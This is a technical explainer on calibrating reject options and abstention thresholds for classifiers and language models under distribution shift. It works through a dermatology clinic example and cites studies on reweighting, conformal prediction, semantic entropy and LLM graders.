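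### Running the estimator and updating it

With 9,000 training examples of 1,000 numbers each, the stored reference data take up about 36 megabytes. Schmaltz compares the computation needed to search them for every new input to that of document search in language-model applications, which is practical for most users.

When the system rejects a photograph, a dermatologist can look at its nearest neighbours among the stored examples to see why, which a score alone would not show. The closest one may be a melanoma that the adaptor missed, or all of them may look nothing like the new photograph.

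The user can also add labelled examples without retraining the adaptor. This changes $q$ and $d$ but not the predictions. The new examples can have labels outside the list of classes. If a clinic adds pictures of shoes, a new shoe picture that lies closest to one of them gets a $q$ of 0, because the adaptor can never predict "shoe". Schmaltz suggests adding such examples instead of training an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, but has not compared the two methods. Adding examples also changes $q$ and $d$ for ordinary inputs, so the clinic should repeat the region search and the final test afterwards.

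The appendix describes nested regions for rejected cases. After finding the region for the highest target, the search removes the calibration cases which that region accepts and looks for a region with a lower target among the rest. A clinic could use these regions to decide which rejected photographs a junior doctor may handle. Each further region is based on fewer calibration cases, so its stated accuracy needs a separate check.

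### Results from the developer alone

The method's developer ran all of these experiments and chose the data, the comparison methods and the settings, which is a common weakness. The code is public, so others can repeat the experiments. To address the limitation to two classes, Schmaltz also tested the method on news articles in four categories. This test is in the code repository rather than the paper, and its articles come from a standard collection, so it adds little evidence about how the method performs on changed data.

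A follow-up study, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Language Models* (Schmaltz, 2025), tested the estimator on a different task, judging the answers of a Phi-3.5 model fine-tuned to put the last three words of a sentence in order. On ordinary Wikipedia sentences, the estimator accepted 55% to 73% of the answers, depending on the fine-tuning method, and 97% to 98% of the accepted answers were correct. On sentences of exactly 60 words, much longer than most of the training sentences, it accepted at most 2%. Accuracy on those accepted answers ranged from 88% to 100%, so some versions missed the 95% target.

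Without any rejection, the fine-tuned models were right on 88% to 91% of the long sentences. The estimator discarded nearly all of these mostly correct answers, and with one version the accepted answers were no more accurate than the rest. That version accepted only between 10 and 30 sentences, so its 88% accuracy on them could be due to chance. Even so, the result contradicts the impression from earlier tests that answers the estimator accepts under distribution shift are almost certainly right.

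Schmaltz claims robustness only to some kinds of change. If more inputs arrive that resemble nothing in the training set, the system rejects them, and accuracy within the region need not fall. Accuracy also need not fall if one class becomes more common, at least for class-conditional accuracy. But the correct label for the same input can also change, for example if dermatologists adopt a new definition of a suspicious mole. The new photographs then still lie close to the old ones, so the estimator accepts them and gives the outdated answer.

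The SDM estimator suits a user who expects unfamiliar inputs, has thousands of clean labelled cases in every class and can review most cases when the data change. If the data are stable, a softmax threshold that passes the exact binomial test is simpler and will usually accept more cases. A user who is unsure can run both on the same labelled cases and compare their coverage at the error limit, including on a sample from a hospital or camera that is new to both methods.

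## Testing the thresholds when incoming data change

Every guarantee described so far applies only to cases like those in the calibration set. When a clinic buys a new camera, sees different patients or adopts a new definition of a suspicious mole, the error rate can exceed the limit even though the calibration was correct.

### How each kind of change breaks a threshold

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input keeps the same chance of having each label. Suppose a system is wrong on 2% of accepted photographs from an old camera and 10% of those from a new one. If the new camera's share of accepted photographs rises from 5% to 50%, the selective error, which is the error rate across all accepted photographs, rises from 2.4% to 6%.

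Under label shift, the class frequencies change, but the cases within each class look the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasonal patterns and public health interventions among the causes in medicine. For example, a system might accept 80% of benign lesions and 50% of malignant ones, and misclassify 1% of the accepted benign lesions and 30% of the accepted malignant ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 photographs at two places that use the same network and threshold.

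| | General practice | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malignant lesions | 5% | 25% |
| Benign lesions accepted (wrong) | 7,600 (76) | 6,000 (60) |
| Malignant lesions accepted (wrong) | 250 (75) | 1,250 (375) |
| Coverage | 78.5% | 72.5% |
| Selective error | 1.9% | 6.0% |

A 5% limit holds at the practice and fails at the clinic, purely because of the class frequencies.

Changing the class frequencies has little effect on selective error when the classes have similar error rates. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) applied a fixed threshold to 200 test sets with moderately altered class frequencies. The average selective error of the commercial model Jev rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on one dataset and from 3.1% to 3.9% on another, though the error on individual test sets may have been higher. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues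 (2026) found a much larger effect when the class that grew consisted of requests for which the classifier had no correct label. When these requests made up 30% of the traffic, accuracy among accepted cases fell to 75.3%, against a target of 90%.

Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. If the network was wrong on 2% of accepted cases and a new definition of a suspicious mole changes the labels of 4% of accepted cases at random, the selective error rises to about 6%.

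### Holding out whole sites, devices or periods

A random split can't show what happens at a new hospital. A better test works as follows:

1. Decide what will be new in use, such as the hospital, the device or the season, and hold out whole units of that kind.
2. Set the threshold on the remaining units. Then freeze the threshold, the score and the model version.
3. Run the frozen system on each held-out unit, and report its coverage, selective error and exact binomial bound separately.
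4. Repeat until every unit has been the held-out one, setting the threshold afresh each time.
5. As a control, pool all the units and repeat the procedure on random splits of the same size, keeping each patient on one side.

If the limit fails on held-out hospitals but holds in the control, the hospitals differ in a way that affects the limit. If it also fails in the control more often than δ allows, the procedure or the software probably contains a mistake. Zhou and Wang recommend the control for this reason. They also want papers to state the bound, δ and the splitting method, and to report how often thresholds fail over repeated splits.

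A single small hospital may not supply enough data to settle the question. Suppose the system accepts 300 photographs there and gets 18 wrong. The observed error is 6% and the upper bound at 95% confidence is 8.8%, but a system with a true error of 5% would make 18 or more errors in about a quarter of such samples. The number of hospitals matters too, because a fifth hospital exchangeable with four tested ones has a 20% chance of a higher error rate than any of them, however many photographs each of the four supplied.

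Splitting the data by the wrong unit makes the test too easy. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) predicted the remaining life of aircraft engines from sensor records, with ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. When they drew calibration rows at random instead of holding out whole engines, the ranges became narrower and contained the true value up to 6 percentage points less often on new engines. In the worst-affected band of remaining life, the drop was up to 12 points.

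### Bounds that held on random splits and failed on grouped ones

As noted earlier, the bounds in the June 2026 audit by Zhou and Wang almost never failed on random splits of simulated data, but failed in 9% to 30% of trials when calibration and testing used different groups. The groups had error rates from 5% to 45% and differed in how well the score separated errors from correct answers. With δ at 10%, the exact binomial bound broke its limit in the following shares of 100 trials:

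| Error limit | Random split | Grouped split | Grouped split, strictest group threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

The betting bound did slightly better. The exact bound's failure rates at the 5% limit are compatible with the allowed 10%, but chance does not explain the 27% failure rate (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%). Average coverage at the 10% limit was almost the same on both kinds of split (64% and 62%), so the excess failures were not visible in it.

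Most failures in the audit's real data came from a few hard groups. For the detector of AI-generated images, each test set contained images from three of seven generators. At a 20% limit, the threshold never failed when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. For faulty machine sounds, at a 40% limit, the threshold failed in 63% of the trials that tested on valves and in none of the others.

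The last column of the table shows a more cautious method, which computes a threshold for each calibration group and uses the strictest. At the 10% limit, this method cut coverage from 62% to 2%. By the audit's formula, each group then needs 83 error-free accepted cases, which a hard group rarely has. The method still provides no guarantee for a new group, which may be harder than any in the calibration set.

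### Clouds over satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 frozen image networks on four collections of satellite and aerial images. They trained a linear classifier on each network's embeddings, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five strengths. The table shows the averages for cloud. Its last column gives the approximate e-AURC of a random ranking, which is $-a \ln a$ for an accuracy of $a$.

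| Cloud strength | Accuracy | e-AURC | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.28 |

As the cloud thickened, rejecting the least confident 10% of images stopped raising accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention cannot work around confident errors. The 10% test exaggerates the problem, because at 15% accuracy, even if every rejected image were misclassified, accuracy would rise only to 16.7%. The e-AURC is a fairer measure. On clear images, ranking by confidence achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over a random ranking, but under the heaviest cloud less than a third.

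A frozen threshold would fail even sooner, because the networks stayed confident as their accuracy fell. Under the heaviest cloud, the gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 32 to 82 percentage points across the networks. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not help. At strength 3, the networks pre-trained on satellite or aerial images had a calibration error of 0.403 with it and 0.400 without it. Ensembles of five classifiers helped only partly. A Gaussian-process classifier, which treats the function it learns as uncertain, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

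Choosing the network that is best calibrated on clear images does not help either, because the networks' ranking by calibration error on those images had almost no relation to their ranking at cloud strength 3 (rank correlation 0.07).

These changes were simulated. At the highest strength, the cloud covers the whole image, so the model should reject everything. A distance score might achieve this where softmax does not. Lehmann and colleagues suggest such scores but did not test them for rejection, and CANARY, which combines distance and confidence, brought only small gains on corrupted photographs.

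### Chest radiographs at new hospitals

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks still ranked radiographs well, but the thresholds for reporting a finding did not transfer. For fluid in the lungs (edema), one network detected 42.4% of cases at NIH but only 1 of 121 at Stanford, although it ranked edema cases above others more than 82% of the time. For some other findings, the share detected rose.

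These thresholds decide when to report a finding, not when to abstain, but both kinds of threshold are cut-offs on the model's output and can fail in the same way. Some of the change may come from the labels, since software extracted them from written reports at NIH, while panels of radiologists assigned them elsewhere.

Low confidence remained a modest sign of error at every site. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's reported findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, which is still far too high for automatic use.

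Chapagai and colleagues also added a second score, based on whether a heat map of the network's attention focused on the chest. A more focused map was associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi. The combined score fitted at NIH therefore ranked errors in Hanoi less accurately than the first score alone. Anyone who combines scores should test both the weights and the threshold on held-out sites. Chapagai and colleagues advise re-tuning thresholds on a local sample before use.

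### Engineering predictions beyond the tested range

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. They used random splits, shifts where new and old conditions overlapped, and hard shifts, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. The table shows how often the 95% ranges contained the true value.

| Method | Random split | Overlapping conditions | Hard shift |
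|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Conformal | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Weighted conformal, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| Cases that weighted conformal rejected | 5% | 22% | 85% |

Under hard shift, the prediction intervals from the 11 methods that always answered contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average. Better tuning on the old data did not help, since improvements there had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under hard shift.

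The weighted method did best because it rejected most cases, including 98% of those outside the tested range. But on the concrete data, where it answered 3% of cases (about eight per run), its predicted ranges contained the true value only 67% of the time.

### Reweighting the old calibration cases

Importance weighting makes old labelled cases represent the new population. Under covariate shift, the weight of a case is $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, and the estimated selective error is

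$$\frac{\sum_{\text{accepted}} w_i e_i}{\sum_{\text{accepted}} w_i},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. A user can estimate the weights without new labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. With equally many of each, an input that this classifier calls new with 80% probability gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

This assumes that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed and that the old data include every kind of new input. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends the approach to old data in which only selected cases have labels, such as moles that a doctor chose to biopsy.

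Under label shift, the weights depend on the class. In the earlier example, malignant cases get a weight of 25/5 = 5 and benign cases get 75/95 = 0.79. Weighting the accepted cases from the general practice this way gives an error rate of 435/7,250, or 6.0%, which is the error rate at the specialist clinic.

The new class frequencies can be estimated from unlabelled cases. Suppose the network, with rejection switched off, classifies 70% of malignant lesions and 4% of benign ones as malignant. If it classifies 20.5% of the new photographs as malignant, the estimated share of malignant lesions is (0.205 − 0.04)/(0.70 − 0.04), or 25%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes this method and its main alternative, which alternates between adjusting the estimated frequencies and adjusting the network's probabilities. Both methods assume that cases within each class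 look the same as before.

Even correct weights can leave coverage low. In the test by Priye and colleagues, reweighting with exact weights brought accuracy back up from 75.3% to 93.5%, but coverage was 45.5%. Estimated weights gave higher coverage but lower accuracy.

Weighted conformal prediction adds the weight of the new case, $w(x)$, to those of the calibration cases. It rejects the new case when

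$$\frac{w(x)}{w(x)+\sum_i w_i} > \alpha,$$

because no finite threshold then reaches the target. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and α is 5%, it rejects any case with a weight above 52.6.

Lawal and colleagues found that the weighted method rejected many cases whenever the effective sample size was small. Where conditions overlapped, it rejected 54% of cases on a dataset with an effective sample size of 12 and at most 1% on datasets where that size was above 120. More accurate weights would not have helped, since the method rejected 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones.

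### Updating the threshold with fresh labels

Of these remedies, only fresh labels also work under concept shift. The user collects labelled cases from the new population and repeats the calibration. To show that a single fixed threshold meets a 5% error limit, the user still needs 59 accepted cases with no errors.

Labels from old data may add little when choosing a threshold for new data. Salem and colleagues applied thresholds chosen on one set of multiple-choice questions to another set. For two of the three language models, the old threshold accepted no answers. Pooling old and new labels worked no better than using the same number of new labels alone.

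Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, worked out how many labels are needed for separate conformal thresholds. For $K$ classes, each class needs at least

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

new labelled cases before its threshold can be finite. With α and δ at 5%, that is 86 per class for two classes and 162 per class for 100. Halving the allowed error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

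Recalibrating with new labels cannot restore accuracy that the network has lost. When Priye and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and labels at a severity of 5%, recalibration raised accuracy to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage. At 10%, the recalibrated system rejected every input.

If labels keep arriving, the user can update continuously. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets out a scheme that revises the threshold as a labelled batch arrives after each change in conditions. It retrains the model only if this helps on the new data without making results on earlier data worse. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, updates after every labelled case:

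$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. A lower $a_t$ gives larger sets. With α at 5% and a step size γ of 0.01, each miss lowers $a_t$ by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so $a_t$ settles when about 5% of sets miss the true label.

The long-run share of misses approaches α no matter how the data change. But the guarantee concerns label coverage, not selective error, and many good months can offset a bad one. The method also needs the true label of every case, including accepted cases that nobody would otherwise check.

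Labels often arrive too late to prevent many predictions on changed data. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) considers a classifier that handles 300 cases a day. If labels take a week, the classifier makes 2,100 predictions before the first labels from a changed population arrive.

### Alarms that work without labels

A user can monitor the rejection rate from the first day. Suppose the system rejected 20% of 1,000 calibration cases. In a batch of 500 new cases from the same population, the rate will typically differ from 20% by about 2.2 percentage points. An alarm set at three times that difference would go off if the rate fell below 13.4% or rose above 26.6%. The lower limit matters because a network that becomes overconfident may reject fewer cases as it makes more errors.

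Distance percentiles allow a similar check. About 25 of 500 familiar cases should have a percentile of 5% or lower, and more than about 43 would be suspicious. Both calculations assume independent cases, so several photographs of one patient should count as one case.

Distance can also pick out individual samples to reject. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) measured how far the distribution of cells in each person's sample was from reference data. The rule rejected about 31% of people. The error rate for their samples was 2.5 times that for the rest. By these figures, rejecting nearly a third of the cases lowered the error rate by about a third, but many of the rejected samples would have had correct results.

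These alarms miss several kinds of change. In the earlier example, the increase in malignant lesions from 5% to 25% raises the rejection rate by only 6 percentage points, so the alarm would probably miss it in a single batch of 500. The average can hide a small group with many errors, and new kinds of input do not raise the distance if their embeddings resemble those of the training data.

Checks on a model's inputs or outputs can't detect pure concept shift, in which the correct answer for a given input changes but the distributions of inputs and outputs stay the same. Lawal and colleagues studied an air-quality sensor whose readings corresponded to different true values as winter arrived and the sensor aged. For each quantity measured, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range. But the conformal intervals contained the true value 86% to 93% of the time from December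 to March, compared with 93% to 97% on earlier held-out hours.

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, monitors of 22 input features occasionally raised alerts before anything had changed, and these alerts were unrelated to the size of the later change. Meanwhile, the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. Priye and colleagues found that monitoring detected only 11.3% of small concept shifts (2.5% severity) within 2,000 test cases.

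An alarm can also go off when the network handles the new inputs well, so it is a reason to label a sample but doesn't measure the error rate.

### Why protection against every change means rejecting widely

Suppose a clinic has unlimited labelled photographs of familiar lesions and unlimited unlabelled photographs of a new kind. The new lesions could all be benign or all be malignant, and the clinic's data would be the same in both cases. A rule that uses only these data must therefore treat the new lesions the same way in both. If it accepts them as either benign or malignant, it will be wrong about all of them in one of the two cases, so it can avoid errors in both only by rejecting them.

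Han and colleagues prove a version of this argument for prediction sets. If a method without new labels must reach its target label coverage in both cases, its sets must be larger than necessary in one of them. Returning every possible label always meets the target, but that amounts to rejecting every input. The proof allows any change in the data. Assuming covariate shift or label shift rules out many of these changes, which is why weighting can work under those assumptions.

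*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) covers the case where only the inputs change. A system learns to copy an expert from labelled examples in an old environment and unlabelled examples in a new one. It acts only while a small set of alternative rules, all consistent with the labelled examples, agrees on what to do. With enough data, it rarely stops in the old environment, and in the new one it performs nearly as well as the expert until it stops. If the two environments have no situations in common, the system cannot learn what the expert would do in the new one, even from unlimited labelled data, so it has to stop.

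Their main result assumes that the expert follows the same rule in both environments. If the correct labels of familiar inputs can also change without limit, any accepted prediction may be wrong, and only a system that rejects everything can guarantee its accuracy. Lawal and colleagues conclude that a guarantee beyond the old data requires other knowledge, such as physical laws or a few measurements under the new conditions. For a clinic, that usually means labelling photographs from the new site before accepting any predictions there.

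## Rejecting answers from language models

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so its prediction is correct if it matches the true label. A language model writes free text, so the user first has to define what counts as a correct answer. Suppose the clinic uses a language model to answer patients' questions from its leaflets. A patient asks when the stitches come out after a mole is removed, and the leaflet says 14 days. "Two weeks" is right, though it shares no words with the leaflet's answer. "After 14 days, and you can swim the next day" gives the right date but adds a claim that may be false. The clinic needs a written rule for such cases, for example that one false claim makes the whole answer wrong.

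Many users can use their model only through a vendor's web service, which returns text but no embeddings, and they cannot see the training data. They have to build a rejection score from the text itself, from token probabilities if the vendor supplies them, or from a second model.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a softmax probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, or in logarithms

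$$\ln P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t.$$

Suppose the four tokens of "Two weeks after surgery" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.95. Their product is 11%, although the answer is right, because the model could also have started with "After" or "In". Longer answers also tend to get lower products. Dividing the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens, $T$, corrects for length and gives 58% after exponentiating, but a long run of easily predicted words can then hide one doubtful number.

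*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the sum and the average on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the small model Qwen-7B at 80% coverage, the selective error was 37.5% for the sum and 44.4% for the average. For multiple-choice questions, a user can avoid the problem by asking for a single letter and rescaling the probabilities of the allowed letters to add up to 1. The largest of these is an ordinary maximum softmax probability.

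Token probabilities need no extra computation, but they are getting harder to obtain. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, and Google's Gemini models stopped doing so with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens, down from 20.

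### Stated confidence

A user can also ask the model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, which adds only a few tokens to the output. However, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

The prompt makes a large difference to how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested a prompt that asks for several candidate answers plus "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, Qwen3-4B was right about a quarter of the time. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 64 percentage points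 with an ordinary prompt and 20 with this one.

Hsiao instead asked models to judge whether a text was faithful to its source, warning them that they had been overconfident in the past and telling them to argue for both possible verdicts before deciding. Calibration error fell by 4.5 points for older models such as GPT-4.1 and by 3.1 for newer ones such as GPT-5.4. The older models lost 1.8 points of accuracy and the newer ones gained 0.7. Nearly all of the calibration gain came from the warning. The prompt also spread the confidence scores more evenly over the scale, which helps a reject option because fewer answers tie. Lowering the scores alone would not help, as with temperature scaling.

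### Agreement among answers grouped by meaning

Asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, shows how stable the answer is. Suppose the model gives these five answers to the question about stitches:

1. "After 14 days."
2. "Two weeks after surgery."
3. "After 10 days."
4. "In a fortnight."
5. "After 14 days, by a nurse."

The user has to group them by meaning before counting. The usual method, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes, uses a small language model trained to recognise whether one sentence implies another, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If $s_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, the semantic entropy is

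$$-\sum_g s_g \ln s_g.$$

| Grouping rule | Group sizes | Share of the largest group | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Each answer implies the other | 3, 1, 1 | 60% | 0.95 |
| Same number of days | 4, 1 | 80% | 0.50 |

The fifth answer implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the fifth because it doesn't mention a nurse, so the strict rule separates them. For short factual answers, comparing only the fact in question works better. The procedure requires generating five answers instead of one, and comparing all ten pairs in both directions takes 20 runs of the small model.

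Five answers grouped by meaning can form only seven patterns of group sizes, so many questions get the same score. If all five answers agree on 60% of questions, a user cannot set a threshold that accepts only 30%. Checking for agreement also misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question 90% of the time, all five answers will repeat it in 59% of cases. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore combines semantic entropy with a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer is correct.

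### A separate verifier

A verifier is a model that reads the question and the proposed answer, ideally with the source text, and returns a probability that the answer is right. This requires one more model call per question. The model that wrote the answer can also serve as the verifier. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* found that Qwen-7B could answer 46.3% of questions at a 10% error rate when it checked its own answers, compared with 0.9% using average token probability. On TruthfulQA, self-checking did worse than summed token probabilities, with error rates among answered questions of 39.5% and 37.5% respectively at 80% coverage.

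A model that repeats a misconception in its answer will probably also accept it when checking that answer, so a different model should make a better verifier. Wang and Zhang cite work in which even a weaker second model added useful information. But different models can make the same mistakes. *SHIFT-JEV* cites a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that models returning probabilities over fixed options make errors on the same items as language models used as judges.

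Checks against an outside source are less exposed to shared mistakes. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared tools for detecting invented citations. Language models raised fewer false alarms when they abstained on the entries where their confidence was lowest. A purpose-built reference checker had a false-alarm rate of only 5.1% without abstaining. When it abstained on the 12% to 14% of entries it could not verify, the share of invented citations it caught rose from 82.0% to 99.2%.

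### How well the scores separate right from wrong answers

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only the model's text. They used four models and, for open-ended answers, three question sets with 500 questions each. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the three sets.

| Score | Answers per question | All four models | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
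| Stated confidence | 1 | 72.2% | 76.6% |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates | 1 | 77.1% | 81.7% |
| The same, averaged over repeated answers | 5 | 82.5% | 80.9% |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 76.1% | 71.7% |
| Support for the final answer among the samples | 6 | 78.3% | 75.0% |
| SteerConf | Several | 82.6% | 79.5% |

SteerConf gives a language model the same question under prompts that call for more or less caution, then multiplies the model's average stated confidence by measures of how consistent its confidence and answers are across those prompts.

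For GPT-5-mini, one call that asked for probabilities over several candidate answers did better than semantic entropy with six calls. Wang and Zhang suggest that this model varies its wording more, which makes agreement harder to detect. Small differences in the last column mean little, because GPT-5-mini made only about 25 errors on one of the three question sets. GPT-5.1 graded the open-ended answers, so its mistakes also affect every figure. When the questions had fixed options, methods that compared the options directly reached about 86%, against 69% for semantic entropy.

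*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tested abstention with GPT-5.5 on 200 cases. At a target label coverage of 95%, the reported error reduction was 0.21 using the model's raw output and 0.35 using a rule that combined several pieces of evidence from the model. A control based on word counts had a larger reduction, 0.39, which the study attributes to the control's poorer initial calibration. A large reduction from abstaining can therefore reflect a weak starting point, so users should compare the errors that remain.

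### From graded questions to a threshold

A good AUROC does not certify an error rate, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The user still needs a calibration set, built as for a classifier but from graded questions:

1. Draw real questions at random from those that users ask, including ones that the leaflets do not answer.
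2. Fix the model version, the prompt, the degree of randomness, the number of samples and the rule for choosing which answer to show.
3. Generate the answers and compute the score exactly as the system will in use.
4. Have people grade the answer that the patient would see, using the written rule and without knowing its score.
5. Run a threshold procedure such as Learn then Test on the scores and grades.

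Suppose the clinic grades 400 questions and sets both the error limit and the failure probability at 5%. All five answers agree on 240 questions, and 6 of those answers are wrong. The observed error is 2.5% and the exact upper bound is 4.9%, so this threshold passes. At least four answers agree on 310 questions, with 13 errors. The upper bound is then 6.6%, so this threshold fails. The clinic therefore accepts only unanimous answers, which gives a coverage of 60%.

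If requiring unanimous agreement had failed, the clinic could not have set a stricter agreement threshold. It could then have used stated confidence to rank answers with the same level of agreement, provided it had planned to do so before looking at the grades.

Conformal methods for text often do not limit the error rate of single answers. Conformal Language Modeling, for example, controls how often a set of responses contains at least one acceptable response, which is similar to label coverage.

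### How an error-prone grader distorts the limit

Grading hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so many users have another language model compare each answer with a reference. Its mistakes distort the observed error as wrong labels do, but the two kinds of mistake usually have different rates. If it marks a share $a$ of right answers as wrong and a share $b$ of wrong answers as right, a true selective error $e$ appears as

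$$e_{\text{observed}} = e(1-b) + (1-e)\,a.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a grader that marks $a$ = 10% of correct answers as wrong and $b$ = 30% of wrong answers as correct. A true error of 5% then appears as 13%, and even a perfect system would appear to have a 10% error and fail a 5% limit. A lenient grader is more dangerous because it can pass a system that should fail. With $a$ = 0 and $b$ = 30%, a true error of 7% appears as 4.9%, which is within the limit.

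Experiments with random grading errors show only the safer kind of failure, in which the system rejects too many answers rather than accepting too many wrong ones. *SCOPE* (2026) reversed up to 20% of the human preferences used to calibrate a judge. The error on clean test cases stayed below the 10% limit, but in many settings the system accepted almost nothing when 20% were reversed. In a similar test by Salem and colleagues, making 10% of the grades wrong cut the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 8.5%. A grader model's mistakes are unlikely to be random. The model will tend to approve plausible wrong answers, which are also the answers most likely to get a high confidence score.

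If the user knows $a$ and $b$, the formula can be solved for the true error:

$$e = \frac{e_{\text{observed}} - a}{1-a-b}.$$

In practice the user estimates both from a sample that people have graded, and the uncertainty of those estimates adds to the uncertainty of the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against reusing the estimates for one grader across several models by default, since a grader may judge some models' answers more accurately than others'. For a reject option, the estimates also have to come from accepted answers, because the limit covers only those.

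A cruder rule does not require $a$. Since $e(1-b)$ cannot exceed the observed error, the true error is at most $e_{\text{observed}}/(1-b)$. If the grader misses up to 30% of errors, the user can meet a 5% limit on the true error by requiring the upper bound on the observed error to be at most 3.5%. But a reliable estimate of $b$ needs many wrong answers, and 1,000 accepted answers with a 5% error rate include only 50. For a few hundred calibration questions, it is simpler to have people grade all the accepted answers.

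A grader can have its own reject option. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the grader searches the web when it is uncertain and passes the case to a person if it is still uncertain. A threshold calibrated on human labels limits the share of wrong verdicts among the cases it judges. But if 95% of the answers are right, a grader that approves everything is wrong in only 5% of its verdicts, even though it misses every error.

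The verifier that supplies the score should not also grade the calibration set. It would give the same wrong answers high scores and mark them correct, so the certified error would be lower than the true error.

### Why a model update voids the calibration

A threshold depends on how often answers with a given score are right, and an update can change this even if the new model is better overall. In Hsiao's tests with the same prompt, calibration error was 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Among OpenAI's models, it was 4.4% for GPT-4.1, 7.6% for GPT-5.2 and 9.1% for GPT-5.4. An answer with a stated confidence of 90% therefore has a different chance of being wrong after an update, and users can't tell this from the answer's text.

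Users also need to recalibrate the threshold after a change in the prompt, the number of samples or the verifier. Salem and colleagues found that a changed prompt required recalibration, and *SHIFT-JEV* sets new thresholds after every update. Users should ask the vendor for a fixed model version where possible. After an update, they can reuse the old questions and reference answers but have to generate, score and grade new answers.

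The limit can be exceeded without any update when new kinds of questions arrive. *SHIFT-JEV* ran 27 tests on changed data with a 10% limit. Using a score learned from several signals, with a certified threshold, the limit was exceeded in 3 to 5 tests, depending on the model. Using the maximum probability with the same certification, it was exceeded in 5 to 15.

### When the evidence disappears

A model answering from a document or video should be less confident when part of that evidence is missing. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this in January 2026 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model saw either 15 to 18 frames of each video or only 6, and stated its confidence with each answer.

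| | 15 to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error without a threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Median stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean top token probability | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective error at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

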